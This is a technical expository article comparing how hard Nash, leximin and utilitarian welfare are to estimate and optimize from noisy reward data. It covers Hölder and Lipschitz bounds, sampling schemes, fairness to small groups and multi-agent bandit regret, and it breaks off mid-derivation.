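# Why Nash and Leximin Welfare Can Be Statistically Harder to Optimize than Utilitarian Welfare

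## Welfare functions, estimated rewards and the meaning of statistical difficulty

In welfare economics, a welfare function combines the well-being of several people into one ranking of a planner's options, usually by assigning each option a single number. Machine learning researchers use the same functions for systems that serve many people with one policy, which is a rule that maps situations to actions. For example, a recommender system that ranks job advertisements may suit one group of applicants and serve another poorly. A language model uses the same weights to answer millions of people who disagree about what a good answer is.

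A party is any person or group whose reward enters the welfare function, such as a user, a demographic group or an organisation. Let M be the number of parties and R₁(π), …, R_M(π) their expected rewards under a policy π. The planner usually has to estimate these rewards from data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models on human preferences, the data are people's choices between two responses, and a statistical model uses those choices to estimate a reward for each response. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), a paper on how to divide the collection of human feedback among people with different preferences, describes a 2024 method by Zhong and colleagues that estimates rewards separately for each party, then optimizes one policy for all of them under a chosen welfare function.

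Every estimate has some error, and the welfare function determines how that error affects the policy. Averaging rewards across parties dilutes an error about one party, but taking their geometric mean can magnify it if that party's reward is close to zero. Two planners with the same data and the same errors can therefore fall short of their own goals by quite different amounts.

### The welfare functions

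Utilitarian welfare is the average of the parties' rewards:

U(π) = (R₁(π) + … + R_M(π)) / M

Nash welfare, which takes its name from John Nash's work on bargaining, is their geometric mean. It requires rewards that are zero or more:

N(π) = (R₁(π) × … × R_M(π))^(1/M)

Egalitarian welfare is the reward of the worst-off party:

E(π) = min(R₁(π), …, R_M(π))

Some researchers leave out the M-th root and maximize the Nash product. For fixed true rewards, this does not change which policy is best, because the root preserves order, but it does change how errors count. Doubling every reward doubles the geometric mean but multiplies the product by 2^M. Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo pointed this out in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) and therefore consider the product an unnatural objective for learning.

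Leximin refines the egalitarian rule. It compares two policies by the reward of the worst-off party, then breaks ties by the second worst-off, and so on. Rewards of (0.3, 0.5, 0.9) rank above (0.3, 0.4, 1.0) because the lowest entries tie and 0.5 exceeds 0.4. Many papers use "leximin" for the rule that considers only the minimum, but the two rules behave differently when the rewards contain errors.

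Utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian welfare all belong to one family, the power means:

W_p(π) = ((R₁(π)^p + … + R_M(π)^p) / M)^(1/p)

Setting p = 1 gives the average. As p approaches 0, the formula tends to the geometric mean, and as p goes to minus infinity, it tends to the minimum. For two parties with rewards of 0.90 and 0.01, welfare is 0.455 at p = 1, about 0.095 at p = 0, about 0.020 at p = −1 and 0.010 as p goes to minus infinity, so lowering p makes welfare depend more on the worse-off party. Cousins (2023), in *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare*, derived the family from axioms. One requires that scaling every reward by some factor scales welfare by the same factor. Another requires that some small transfer from the best-off to the worst-off party does not reduce welfare. Together, the axioms allow only weighted power means with p at most 1.

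Leximin lies outside the family. The limit at minus infinity gives the minimum, which doesn't break ties, and no numerical function can reproduce the leximin order when rewards can take any real value. A planner who follows leximin therefore can't measure a shortfall in welfare with a single number, and has to measure it separately at each position in the ranking from worst off to best off.

### From estimated welfare to a chosen policy

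The obvious thing to do with estimated rewards is to treat them as true. The plug-in policy is the one that maximizes welfare computed in this way. Write W(π) for the true welfare of a policy and Ŵ(π) for the estimated welfare, π* for the policy that maximizes W, and π̂ for the plug-in policy, which maximizes Ŵ. Let Δ be the largest gap between Ŵ(π) and W(π) over all policies. Then:

W(π*) ≤ Ŵ(π*) + Δ

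Ŵ(π*) ≤ Ŵ(π̂)

Ŵ(π̂) ≤ W(π̂) + Δ

The first and last lines hold because every policy's estimated welfare is within Δ of its true welfare, and the middle line holds because no policy has higher estimated welfare than π̂. Together they imply W(π*) − W(π̂) ≤ 2Δ. The left side is the suboptimality of the plug-in policy, the welfare lost by acting on estimates. This loss reaches 2Δ only when the planner underestimates the best policy's welfare by Δ and overestimates the chosen policy's welfare by Δ.

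The maximum in Δ is over all policies, including bad ones, because a bad policy can be chosen if its welfare is overestimated. The argument holds wherever the errors come from. Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, proved a version of it for games whose payoffs a researcher can only sample from a simulator, and Cousins proved one for welfare over groups. How large Δ is when the estimated rewards are slightly wrong depends on the welfare function.

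### From reward error to welfare error

Suppose a planner is evaluating one policy for two parties. The planner knows the first party's reward, 0.90, exactly and overestimates the second party's by 0.01. The second party's true reward is 0.01 in one case and 0.50 in the other.

| Rewards | Average | Minimum | Geometric mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (0.90, 0.01) | 0.455 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.009 |
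| Estimated (0.90, 0.02) | 0.460 | 0.020 | 0.134 | 0.018 |
| Error | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| True (0.90, 0.50) | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.671 | 0.450 |
| Estimated (0.90, 0.51) | 0.705 | 0.510 | 0.677 | 0.459 |
| Error | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

Only the geometric mean's error differs between the two cases. When the second party is at 0.50, that error is about 0.007, which is smaller than the minimum's error. When the second party is near zero, the same mistake in the estimate produces an error almost six times as large.

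An error of this size can change the decision. Suppose the alternative is an equal policy that gives each party 0.12, and the planner knows this exactly. The equal policy is better, with a true Nash welfare of 0.12 against 0.095 for the lopsided one. But the planner has estimated 0.134 for the lopsided policy, so they choose it and lose 0.025 of Nash welfare. With the same faulty estimate, a utilitarian planner would still correctly choose the lopsided policy, and an egalitarian planner would still correctly choose the equal one.

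Two definitions make the contrast general. Let u and v be two lists of rewards, and let d be the largest difference between them for any one party. A welfare function is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number λ such that

|W(u) − W(v)| ≤ λ · d

for all u and v. It is Hölder with exponent α, where α lies above 0 and is at most 1, if

|W(u) − W(v)| ≤ λ · d^α

A Lipschitz function is the case α = 1. When α is below 1, the second condition allows small reward errors to cause much larger welfare errors. For example, with α = 1/2 and λ = 1, a reward error of 0.0001 can cause a welfare error as large as 0.01.

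The average and the minimum are both Lipschitz with λ = 1, as the survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) records, because changing each reward by at most d changes their average and minimum by at most d. The geometric mean of two rewards is not Lipschitz on a range that includes zero. Its rate of change in the second reward is ½√(R₁/R₂), which grows without limit as R₂ falls to zero. It is Hölder with exponent 1/2, because √(x + d) never exceeds √x + √d. The product is Lipschitz for rewards between 0 and 1, so the steepness comes from taking the root. Since the product and the geometric mean have the same best policy, part of the apparent difficulty here depends on the scale the planner uses to measure loss.

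The step from welfare error to a number of samples uses a standard tool. Suppose every observed reward lies between 0 and 1, and the planner has K averages to estimate, one for each party under each policy. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded observations strays from its mean, all K estimates are within η of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ once each rests on

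n = ln(2K/δ) / (2η²)

observations. To hold welfare error to ε under a Lipschitz function, the planner sets η = ε/λ, and n grows as λ²/ε². This is the ordinary rate. Under a Hölder function the rewards have to be accurate to (ε/λ)^(1/α), a conversion that Cousins states as a theorem, and n grows as (λ/ε)^(2/α). The same exponent turns up well outside welfare economics. *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which treats objectives that distort probabilities in the way people seem to, arrives at about 1/ε^(2/α) samples for Hölder distortions and 1/ε² for Lipschitz ones.

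With ten policies, two parties, 95% confidence and a permitted welfare error of 0.05, the Lipschitz calculation with λ = 1 gives a requirement of 1,337 observations per average, and the Hölder calculation with α = 1/2 gives about 535,000. The Hölder figure comes from a worst-case argument, and a better argument sometimes reduces it substantially.

### Four senses of "harder"

Researchers who call one welfare function harder to optimize than another may mean that its error falls at a slower rate as data is added. At the ordinary rate, halving the error takes four times the data. If the exponent is 1/2 and no other method does better, halving the error takes sixteen times the data, and the disadvantage grows as the target error shrinks.

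"Harder" may also mean a larger constant in front of the same rate. If every party's reward stays above some positive floor, the geometric mean has a bounded slope, so it is Lipschitz and its error shrinks at the ordinary rate. The slope can still be large, however. In the worked example it is about 4.7 when the second party's reward is 0.01, against 0.5 for the average. The number of samples needed grows with the square of the slope, so for small errors in that one reward Nash welfare needs about 90 times as many observations as the average. When the second party's reward is 0.50, the factor is 1.8. The minimum can also have a larger constant than the average, even though λ is 1 for both. When the parties' errors are independent, they partly cancel in the average, whose typical error falls as one over the square root of M. They don't cancel in the minimum, because it depends on only one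 party's reward.

Sometimes a planner needs data on more policies, not just more observations. A fixed record of past decisions may contain a million observations of cautious policies and none of bold ones. Analysts summarise this with a coverage coefficient, a multiplier on the error that is large when the record holds little information about the policies that matter. When welfare is the average reward, a pessimistic method, which scores each policy by the lowest welfare still plausible, can work with good data on the best policy alone. A welfare function that measures each party's reward relative to a reference, such as the reward from that party's worst response, may also require data on that response, even though no sensible policy would choose it.

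The last sense is instability of the chosen policy. The plug-in inequality limits the welfare lost but does not ensure that the plug-in policy resembles the best one, which is a serious gap for leximin. Let policy A give two parties 0.300 and 0.900, and policy B give them 0.299 and 0.310. Leximin ranks A first, but if the planner overestimates the lowest reward under B by 0.002, it chooses B. The worst-off party then loses only 0.001, while the other party drops from 0.900 to 0.310. Collecting more data shrinks the error, but no fixed accuracy is always enough, because the gap between the two policies' lowest rewards can be smaller still. This instability is not a problem for a planner who cares only about the minimum. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) identifies it in classifiers trained to satisfy a leximin-type rule on the error rates of groups, where an arbitrarily small mistake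 about the worst group's error rate can greatly change the later groups' error rates.

### Computation, and what a bound establishes

All four senses concern data, and a separate literature concerns computing time. Dividing indivisible goods to maximize Nash welfare is NP-hard even for simple valuations, as Zhang and colleagues note in reviewing earlier work. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Leximin Approximation* (2023) lists problems in which finding a leximin optimum is NP-hard, including assigning papers to referees. These results hold even when the planner knows every reward exactly, so better data would not help. Conversely, a planner with only ten policies can compute every welfare function by hand and still lack the data to tell which policy is best.

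An upper bound on the number of samples needed guarantees that some method will have error at most ε with that many samples. A lower bound means that with fewer samples, every method will exceed that error on some problem. The Lipschitz and Hölder calculations above are upper bounds. A worse upper bound for Nash welfare than for the average doesn't show that Nash welfare is harder to optimize, since the proof may just be loose. Showing that requires a lower bound for Nash welfare that exceeds an upper bound for the average on the same class of problems.

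Lower bounds usually rest on two situations that cannot be distinguished from the data. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) contains an example. One party always receives 1. The other receives 1 with probability q and otherwise 0, so Nash welfare is √q. If q is 0, the second party's observations are all zeros. If q is slightly above 4ε², Nash welfare is above 2ε, but n observations are still all zeros with probability (1 − q)^n. An estimator gives the same estimate in both situations when the observations are all zeros, and no estimate is within ε of both 0 and a value above 2ε. To keep the chance of failure below δ, n must be about ln(1/δ)/(4ε²), which is close to 300 for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. The same reasoning gives only 14 observations for the average, which is (1 + q)/2 in this example.

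The example is about estimating welfare, which a planner does not always need to do to choose a policy. In this case, though, choosing is also difficult. Suppose there is also a fallback policy known to give both parties 0.05. After a run of zeros, the planner must either keep the uncertain policy, which loses 0.05 of Nash welfare if q is 0, or switch to the fallback, which loses 0.05 if q is 0.01.

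However, the comparison of 300 with 14 does not settle whether Nash welfare is statistically harder. The number of samples Nash welfare requires grows as 1/ε², the ordinary rate, and the average requires the same rate whenever a party's rewards vary as much as fair coin tosses. For two parties with rewards between 0 and 1, the Hölder figure of 1/ε⁴ is more samples than are needed. The variance of a reward in that range is at most its mean, so a reward with a mean close to zero varies little. The estimate of R₂ is therefore off by roughly √(R₂/n). The slope of the geometric mean is proportional to 1/√R₂, so multiplying the two cancels R₂ and leaves an error of order 1/√n. Zhang and colleagues rely on variance-sensitive estimates of this kind in their own analysis.

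The cancellation fails if the noise stays constant as the reward approaches zero, which seems likely when the estimates come from a reward model fitted to comparisons. It also fails with three or more parties, even for rewards between 0 and 1, because the slope of the geometric mean then grows faster than 1/√R as one party's reward R goes to zero.

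## Estimating welfare from samples of each party

With three or more parties, or with noise that does not shrink near zero, the error in Nash welfare depends on how steeply welfare rises as a party's reward leaves zero. Cousins calculates this for every power mean, using plug-in estimates based on n observations of each party's reward under each policy. Each party i also has a weight wᵢ, for example its share of the population, and the weights add up to 1:

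W_p = (w₁R₁^p + … + w_M R_M^p)^(1/p)

At p = 0 this becomes R₁^w₁ × … × R_M^w_M. Weights of 1/M give back the unweighted formulas.

### The slope at zero

Differentiating with respect to one party's reward gives

∂W_p/∂Rᵢ = wᵢ (W_p / Rᵢ)^(1−p)

At p = 1 the bracket drops out, so the slope is wᵢ regardless of the rewards. For lower p, the slope also depends on the ratio of overall welfare to the party's own reward.

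Now let Rᵢ fall to zero while the other rewards stay fixed and positive. If p lies strictly between 0 and 1, welfare settles at a positive level, because the other parties still contribute, and the ratio grows without limit. At p = 0 welfare does fall to zero, but only as fast as Rᵢ^wᵢ, so the ratio still grows without limit. If p is negative, the term wᵢRᵢ^p dominates the sum and W_p is close to wᵢ^(1/p) × Rᵢ. The ratio then tends to wᵢ^(1/p), and the slope tends to

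wᵢ × wᵢ^((1−p)/p) = wᵢ^(1/p) = wᵢ^(−1/|p|)

The harmonic mean (p = −1) provides a check on the formula. For two equally weighted parties, one at 1 and the other at R, it equals 2R/(1 + R), whose slope at R = 0 is 2. The formula also gives (1/2)^(−1) = 2.

The next table is for two equal parties, one with a reward of 1. The last column gives the rise in welfare when the other party's reward goes from 0 to 0.01.

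| p | Slope at zero | Rise in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 1/2 | infinite | 0.053 |
| 1/4 | infinite | 0.125 |
| 0 (Nash) | infinite | 0.100 |
| −1/10 | 1,024 | 0.077 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 2 | 0.020 |
| minus infinity (minimum) | 1 | 0.010 |

Sensitivity to error rises from the average towards Nash welfare, peaks near p = 0, and falls again towards the minimum, so giving more priority to the worse-off party doesn't always make welfare more sensitive. Every power mean with p at or below 0 is zero when one party is at zero. That property alone doesn't explain the high sensitivity, because the minimum shares it and has a slope that never exceeds 1.

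A smaller weight makes Nash welfare steeper when a party's reward is near zero. A party with a small weight has little effect over most of its range of rewards, but a reward of zero still makes Nash welfare zero, so most of the fall happens close to zero. Suppose every other party has a reward of 1. If a party with weight 1/2 has a reward of 0.001, Nash welfare is about 0.03. If its weight is 0.1, Nash welfare is about 0.50, and a planner who estimates the reward as zero instead of 0.001 underestimates Nash welfare by about 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1.

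### From slopes to numbers of observations

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let w_min be the smallest weight. For p < 0, Cousins shows that the power mean is Lipschitz with λ = w_min^(−1/|p|), which tends to 1 as p goes to minus infinity. For 0 < p ≤ 1, it is Hölder with exponent p and λ = 1/p. Nash welfare is Hölder with exponent w_min and λ = 1.

Cousins also states that the exponent w_min works for every p up to 1, but that can't be right for small positive p. With p = 1/4 and two equal weights, it would limit the effect of a reward change of 0.01 to √0.01 = 0.1, but the table above shows a change of 0.125. This error does not affect the sample bounds for positive p, because they use the exponent p instead.

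Each of these results converts into a number of observations per party, through the required reward accuracy of (ε/λ)^(1/α). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average and the minimum need 1/ε², a power mean with negative p needs w_min^(−2/|p|)/ε², and one with p between 0 and 1 needs (1/(pε))^(2/p). For Nash welfare the figure is 1/ε^(2/w_min), which becomes 1/ε^(2M) when the M parties have equal weights. At ε = 0.1:

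| Parties | Average or minimum | Harmonic mean | Nash welfare | Reward accuracy needed for Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000,000,000 | 0.00001 |

The harmonic mean gives more priority to the worst-off party than Nash welfare does, but with five parties its bound is four million times smaller than Nash welfare's. If p stays a fixed distance from 0 and no party's weight is much below 1/M, the bound grows only as a power of M. The bound grows exponentially in 1/w_min at p = 0, and exponentially in 1/|p| as p approaches 0 from either side.

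The difficulty also depends on measuring rewards rather than losses. Researchers in fair machine learning often minimize a power mean of the parties' losses, which Cousins calls "malfare", with p at least 1 so that the largest losses count most. Malfare is Lipschitz with λ = 1 for every such p, because the party that matters most has a large loss, far from the steep region at zero. However, a planner who wants to maximize Nash welfare can't minimize malfare instead, because the two objectives generally lead to different policies.

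### When the worst case applies

All of these numbers are worst-case upper bounds, and Cousins warns that Lipschitz and Hölder constants describe the power means only coarsely. When the parties' rewards are nearly equal, every power mean is close to linear and behaves much like the average. Some of the bounds are loose even when rewards are near zero. For two equally weighted parties at ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 6.6 × 10¹² observations for p = 1/4 and 10,000 for Nash welfare. Yet a reward error of 0.01 changes the two functions by similar amounts (0.125 and 0.100).

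Whether the exponent 2M for Nash welfare is too high depends on the noise. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one party receives 1 with probability q and otherwise 0, while the other M − 1 parties always receive 1. Nash welfare is then q^(1/M). With n observations a planner cannot reliably tell q = 0 from q = 1/n, so the error is about n^(−1/M), and reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε^M observations. For rewards between 0 and 1, the earlier two-party variance argument gives an upper bound with the same exponent, up to logarithmic factors. With five parties and ε = 0.1, that is about 100,000 observations instead of ten billion. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound with this exponent for bandits, where the planner learns by trying policies.

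If each observation instead carries normally distributed noise of fixed size, the planner cannot distinguish a reward of zero from one of about 1/√n. Nash welfare can then be wrong by n^(−1/(2M)), so the number of samples needed for error ε does grow as 1/ε^(2M). Nash welfare therefore has a slower rate than the average once there are two parties under fixed normal noise, compared with three when rewards are bounded.

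Cousins ran a simulation in which the noise did not shrink, with one policy and two parties. The parties had true rewards of 0.999 and 0.001 and weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Each observation was drawn uniformly from an interval of width 1 around the true reward. The planner averaged 100 observations per party, and Cousins repeated the simulation 5,000 times for each setting.

True Nash welfare in this example is 0.10. The average of 100 observations has a standard deviation of 0.029, which is 29 times the low reward. If the estimate of that reward is one standard deviation too high, estimated Nash welfare is 0.31. With the same noise, the weighted average has a standard deviation of only about 0.02.

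Cousins then varied one quantity at a time. The spread of the estimates was very wide for p near 0 and narrowed as p moved away from 0 in either direction. The spread also widened sharply as the low reward approached zero. It was extremely wide when the low-reward party had a tiny weight and narrowed greatly as that weight rose towards 1/2. When Cousins increased the sample size from ten to a million, the estimates of Nash welfare converged slowly.

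The worst-case formula is too cautious even here, at least for large samples. After a million observations, it still allows an error of 0.066 when a reward estimate is off by one standard deviation. But the estimate of the low reward is then accurate to about 0.0003, so the slope at 0.001 predicts the error better than the slope at zero does, and it implies an error of about 0.01.

An appendix repeats the simulation with rewards that are either 0 or 1, using means of 0.99 and 0.01, equal weights and 50 observations. The variance of the low reward is now tiny, and Cousins finds it surprising that the estimates remain so spread out. They are spread out because about 60% of samples contain no reward of 1 for the low-reward party, which makes estimated Nash welfare zero, while a single 1 raises the estimate to about 0.14. The true value is 0.10.

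### Stopping early on easy problems

A planner who fixes the sample size in advance has to allow for the worst case. Progressive sampling avoids this by collecting data in rounds and stopping once the answer is clear. Each extra look at the data is another chance to be misled by luck, so the stopping rule has to correct for repeated looks. *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem* (Cousins, 2022) gives a procedure that does this.

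In each round, the planner multiplies the sample size by a fixed factor, such as two, and computes a confidence interval for every party's reward under every policy. The planner divides the allowed probability of error, δ, among the rounds. It computes a lower bound on each policy's welfare from the lower ends of the intervals and an upper bound from the upper ends. The candidate is the policy with the highest lower bound. Sampling stops when no policy's upper bound exceeds the candidate's lower bound by more than 2ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the candidate's true welfare is then within 2ε of the best available.

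Suppose policy A gives two parties 0.90 and 0.50, policy B gives them 0.90 and 0, and the planner knows each reward to within 0.05. Nash welfare lies between 0.62 and 0.72 under A and between 0 and 0.22 under B. The interval for B is twice as wide, but this doesn't matter because B cannot be the better policy. With ε = 0.06, the planner can stop. A fixed sample based on the Hölder bound would require a reward accuracy of 0.0036, which takes nearly 200 times as many observations.

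The hard cases for Nash welfare are therefore those where even the best policies leave some party with a reward close to zero. If rewards cannot exceed 1 and some policy has Nash welfare of 0.5, then the best policy gives every party a reward of at least 0.5^M, where M is the number of parties. This lower bound is 0.25 for two parties, which is well away from the steep region near zero, but it falls to about 0.03 for five parties and 0.001 for ten.

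Looking repeatedly increases the required sample by only a small factor. With five parties, ten policies, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, reaching the worst-case Nash bound takes about 44 rounds of doubling. Dividing δ by 44 raises the number of observations needed for a given accuracy by about half, and doubling can overshoot the necessary size by a factor of up to two. The planner therefore collects at most about three times the sample that would have sufficed had the necessary size been known in advance. The worst-case bound, including its constants and logarithms, is tens of trillions of observations.

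A planner who doesn't know how fast the welfare estimate converges can leave the number of rounds open and give each successive round a smaller share of δ. This version works for any welfare function that is continuous and never falls when a party's reward rises, so it covers Nash welfare. The sample size is then unpredictable and can still be enormous on a hard problem.

### Parties with little data

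So far every party has had the same number of observations. In practice, minority groups often have far fewer. Cousins's main argument in the 2022 paper is that a planner will overfit to these groups, mistaking luck in their small samples for real benefit.

Suppose twenty policies all give a small group a true reward of 0.30 and are equally good for everyone else. If the group's rewards are 0 or 1 and the planner has 25 independent observations for each policy, the estimates of the group's reward have a standard deviation of about 0.09. The highest of the twenty estimates will typically be near 0.47. The planner picks that policy and reports that the group is doing reasonably well, although its true reward is still 0.30. With 2,500 observations for each policy, the highest estimate would be near 0.32.

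This error also affects utilitarian planners, but the group's small weight limits how much the error changes the average. A welfare function that prioritizes the worse-off puts more weight on the rewards the planner knows least about. A policy can therefore look fair in the data but be systematically worse for the minority when it is used.

One of Cousins's remedies is pessimism, which uses the same lower bound on welfare as progressive sampling. A group with little data has wide intervals, so its apparent gains count for less until more observations confirm them. The bound only requires that welfare never falls when a reward rises. It needs no Lipschitz constant and can be much tighter than a Lipschitz bound. If two rewards are 4 ± 1 and 9 ± 8, their minimum must lie between 1 and 5, or 3 ± 2. The Lipschitz bound uses the larger error, ± 8.

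With Nash welfare or the minimum, though, pessimism can't choose between policies if some party's interval reaches zero under every policy, because all the lower bounds are then zero. A very small group could cause this problem for a long time.

The other remedy is to collect more data from the parties whose data most improve the welfare estimate. Cousins rejects equal sampling and sampling in proportion to population as general rules, though both sound fair. If a planner wants to estimate the minimum of two rewards whose true values are 1 and 10, nearly all the samples should come from the first party. Once the second party's reward is known to within 9, measuring it more precisely does not improve the estimate of the minimum.

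For power means there is an approximate rule. An interval of half-width cᵢ based on nᵢ observations shrinks by about cᵢ/(2nᵢ) with one more observation. Multiplying this by the slope of the welfare function gives the value of that observation:

(cᵢ / 2nᵢ) × wᵢ (W_p / Rᵢ)^(1−p)

Cousins derives the rule for losses and notes that the same reasoning applies to welfare. For the average, the last factor is 1, so the rule doesn't depend on rewards. For Nash welfare, it is N/Rᵢ, so with equal weights, intervals and sample sizes, an observation of a party with a reward of 0.01 is worth 90 times as much as one of a party with a reward of 0.90. The true rewards are unknown, so the planner has to use current estimates. After each batch, an algorithm in the same paper recalculates the expected gain from sampling each party, divides it by the cost of sampling that party, and samples the party with the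 highest result.

### Mean welfare minus a standard deviation

Like Nash welfare, the mean reward minus α times the standard deviation of rewards across people is an inequality-averse objective with an infinite slope at zero. A larger α means a stronger dislike of inequality. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies how a planner can maximize this objective for a large population whose rewards nobody observes directly. Each person's tastes are described by a list of d numbers, scaled to length 1, and each possible response of a language model is described by another list of d numbers. A person's reward is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The planner learns about tastes only by asking people which of two responses they prefer.

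One question per person is enough to estimate mean welfare, because the planner only needs the average of the taste lists. Estimating the standard deviation also requires their second moments, the averages of products of two entries, which single questions cannot reveal. Suppose half the population has some taste and the other half has exactly the opposite taste. Whatever that taste is, every question splits the population evenly and every response has a mean reward of zero. But some responses leave everyone indifferent, while others please half the population and displease the other half. With two questions per person, the planner can distinguish these two kinds of response.

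Nash welfare is harder to recover from moments. Ge and colleagues define it as the mean logarithm of rewards, and they approximate it only when all rewards lie in a known interval above zero. Adding an offset to the rewards could also keep them above zero. If the highest reward in the interval is four times the lowest, two moments reduce the approximation error to 0.04. If it is a hundred times the lowest, getting the error below 0.05 takes 13 moments, and in their analysis the number of people needed to estimate the thirteenth moment grows as d⁷.

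The standard-deviation objective needs only two moments, but taking the square root of the variance can increase the error. Suppose the lists describing responses have length at most 1. The planner can then estimate mean welfare to within ε by sampling a number of people proportional to d/ε². If each person answers two questions, a sample of the same order, apart from a logarithmic factor, gives both moments to within ε. The variance is then accurate to within 3ε. Since |√x − √y| is at most √|x − y|, the error in the standard deviation can grow to √(3ε), and the error bound for the whole objective is ε + α√(3ε). With α = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.18, compared with 0.01 for the mean. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 90,000 times as many people.

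As with the geometric mean of two rewards, the cause is the infinite slope of the square root at zero, but here the quantity under the root is zero when people agree rather than when someone is badly off. If the standard deviation is at least 0.5, the same variance error of 0.03 changes it by no more than 0.06, and the ordinary rate returns. Noise also matters here. If the planner could observe rewards directly, the sample standard deviation would become more accurate as people came to agree, but answers to random comparisons stay noisy even when everyone has the same tastes. Ge and colleagues prove only an upper bound for this objective, so a better estimator might still reach the ordinary rate.

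## Bandits with many parties: the product and the geometric mean

Showing that one welfare function is harder to learn than another requires a lower bound as well as an upper bound. Research on bandits provides the lower bound for Nash welfare. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among K options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. The learner therefore gathers its own data, and it loses reward in every round it spends finding out that an arm is poor.

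*Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hossain, Micha and Shah, 2021) extended the bandit problem to many parties. Each pull of an arm gives each of the M parties a random reward between 0 and 1. The mean reward depends on both the party and the arm, and the learner knows none of the means in advance. One of the paper's examples is a conference choosing how to organise its review process, which affects several research communities.

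A policy in this setting is a probability distribution over the arms. Suppose four parties out of ten receive 1 from the first arm and 0 from the second, and the other six receive the reverse. A utilitarian learner ends up always pulling the second arm. If the learner instead pulls the first arm with probability p, the Nash welfare is the product of expected rewards, p⁴(1 − p)⁶, which is highest at p = 0.4. The learner has to compute Nash welfare from expected rewards, not from each pull separately, because every pull gives some party nothing and so has a Nash welfare of zero.

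Over T rounds, regret is T times the welfare of the best policy, minus the total welfare of the policies the learner chose. If regret grows as √T, the average loss per round falls at the ordinary rate of 1/√T.

Some bandit papers use "Nash regret" for a measure of fairness between rounds rather than between parties. In *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), each round serves a new user, and welfare is the geometric mean over rounds of a single stream of expected rewards. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) extends this measure to power means, and *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) applies the geometric mean to the arms pulled in each run before averaging over runs. The 2022 paper describes Nash regret as the more challenging benchmark because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean, so Nash regret is at least as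 large as average regret. That inequality alone does not imply a slower rate.

### The product has √T regret

Hossain and colleagues measured welfare by the Nash product, without the M-th root. Their analysis starts from an inequality for numbers between 0 and 1:

|a₁a₂…a_M − b₁b₂…b_M| ≤ |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a_M − b_M|

It holds because we can replace the a's with the b's one at a time. Each replacement changes the product by the difference between the two numbers times the other factors, which are all at most 1. The product is therefore Lipschitz on the whole range from 0 to 1, including at zero.

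Their best algorithm is a version of UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard bandit method that uses optimistic estimates of uncertain rewards. In the simplest version, the learner adds a margin to each estimated reward, wide enough that the inflated estimate is very likely above the true mean. It then chooses the distribution over arms with the highest welfare under the inflated estimates. If those estimates are all above the true means, this inflated welfare is at least the true welfare of the best distribution, so the loss in a round is at most the amount by which the margins inflate the welfare of the chosen distribution. An arm with few observations has a wide margin, which encourages the learner to pull it, and pulling it narrows the margin.

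After n pulls of an arm, the margin for each party is about 1/√n, so the margins over those n pulls sum to 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, or about 2√n. With K arms pulled T/K times each, the total is about 2√(KT) per party, and by the inequality, the product regret is at most M times this total. The same argument works for the average and the minimum, because both are Lipschitz and neither falls when a reward rises.

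Hossain and colleagues proved regret of order MK√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and an alternative bound of √M × K^(3/2) × √T. Two simpler algorithms, which separate exploring from exploiting, had regret of order T^(2/3). With one party, this is the ordinary bandit problem, where no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(KT), so √T is the best possible growth rate.

Their UCB algorithm adds its margin to the product. This makes choosing the distribution a difficult optimization problem, and they left open whether an efficient method exists. Jones, Nguyễn and Nguyen (2022), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret*, solved the problem by adding a margin to each reward before multiplying. The logarithm of the product is then concave, and standard software can maximize it. Their regret bound is √(MKT) + MK. A second, inefficient algorithm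 achieves √(KT) + M²K, so the number of parties no longer affects the term that grows with T.

### The geometric mean and its hard instance

The geometric mean is not Lipschitz near zero, so the argument for the product does not carry over. Zhang and colleagues studied the same bandit with the M-th root restored. They proved that regret grows as T^((M−1)/M), and that no algorithm can improve on this exponent. In full, leaving out logarithms of T, their upper bound is K^(2/M) × T^((M−1)/M) + K, and their lower bound is

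((log K)³ / M³) × K^(1/M) × T^((M−1)/M)

for large T and M at least log K. The right dependence on the number of arms and parties remains open.

The lower bound comes from a problem in which parties 2 to M receive 1 from every arm. Party 1 receives 0 from K − 1 of the arms, while the remaining arm gives it 1 with probability K/T and 0 otherwise. If the learner chooses this good arm with probability p, Nash welfare is (pK/T)^(1/M).

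A learner that spreads its pulls evenly will pull the good arm about T/K times during the whole run. The arm pays party 1 once in T/K pulls on average, so the learner can expect a single payment in T rounds, and in about 37% of runs it sees none. Until that payment arrives, every arm looks the same. Betting on one arm doesn't help, because the bet is wrong K − 1 times out of K and party 1 then has an expected reward of zero. The learner's best option is to keep spreading its pulls evenly, which yields Nash welfare of (1/T)^(1/M) instead of (K/T)^(1/M). The loss per round is

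(K^(1/M) − 1) × T^(−1/M)

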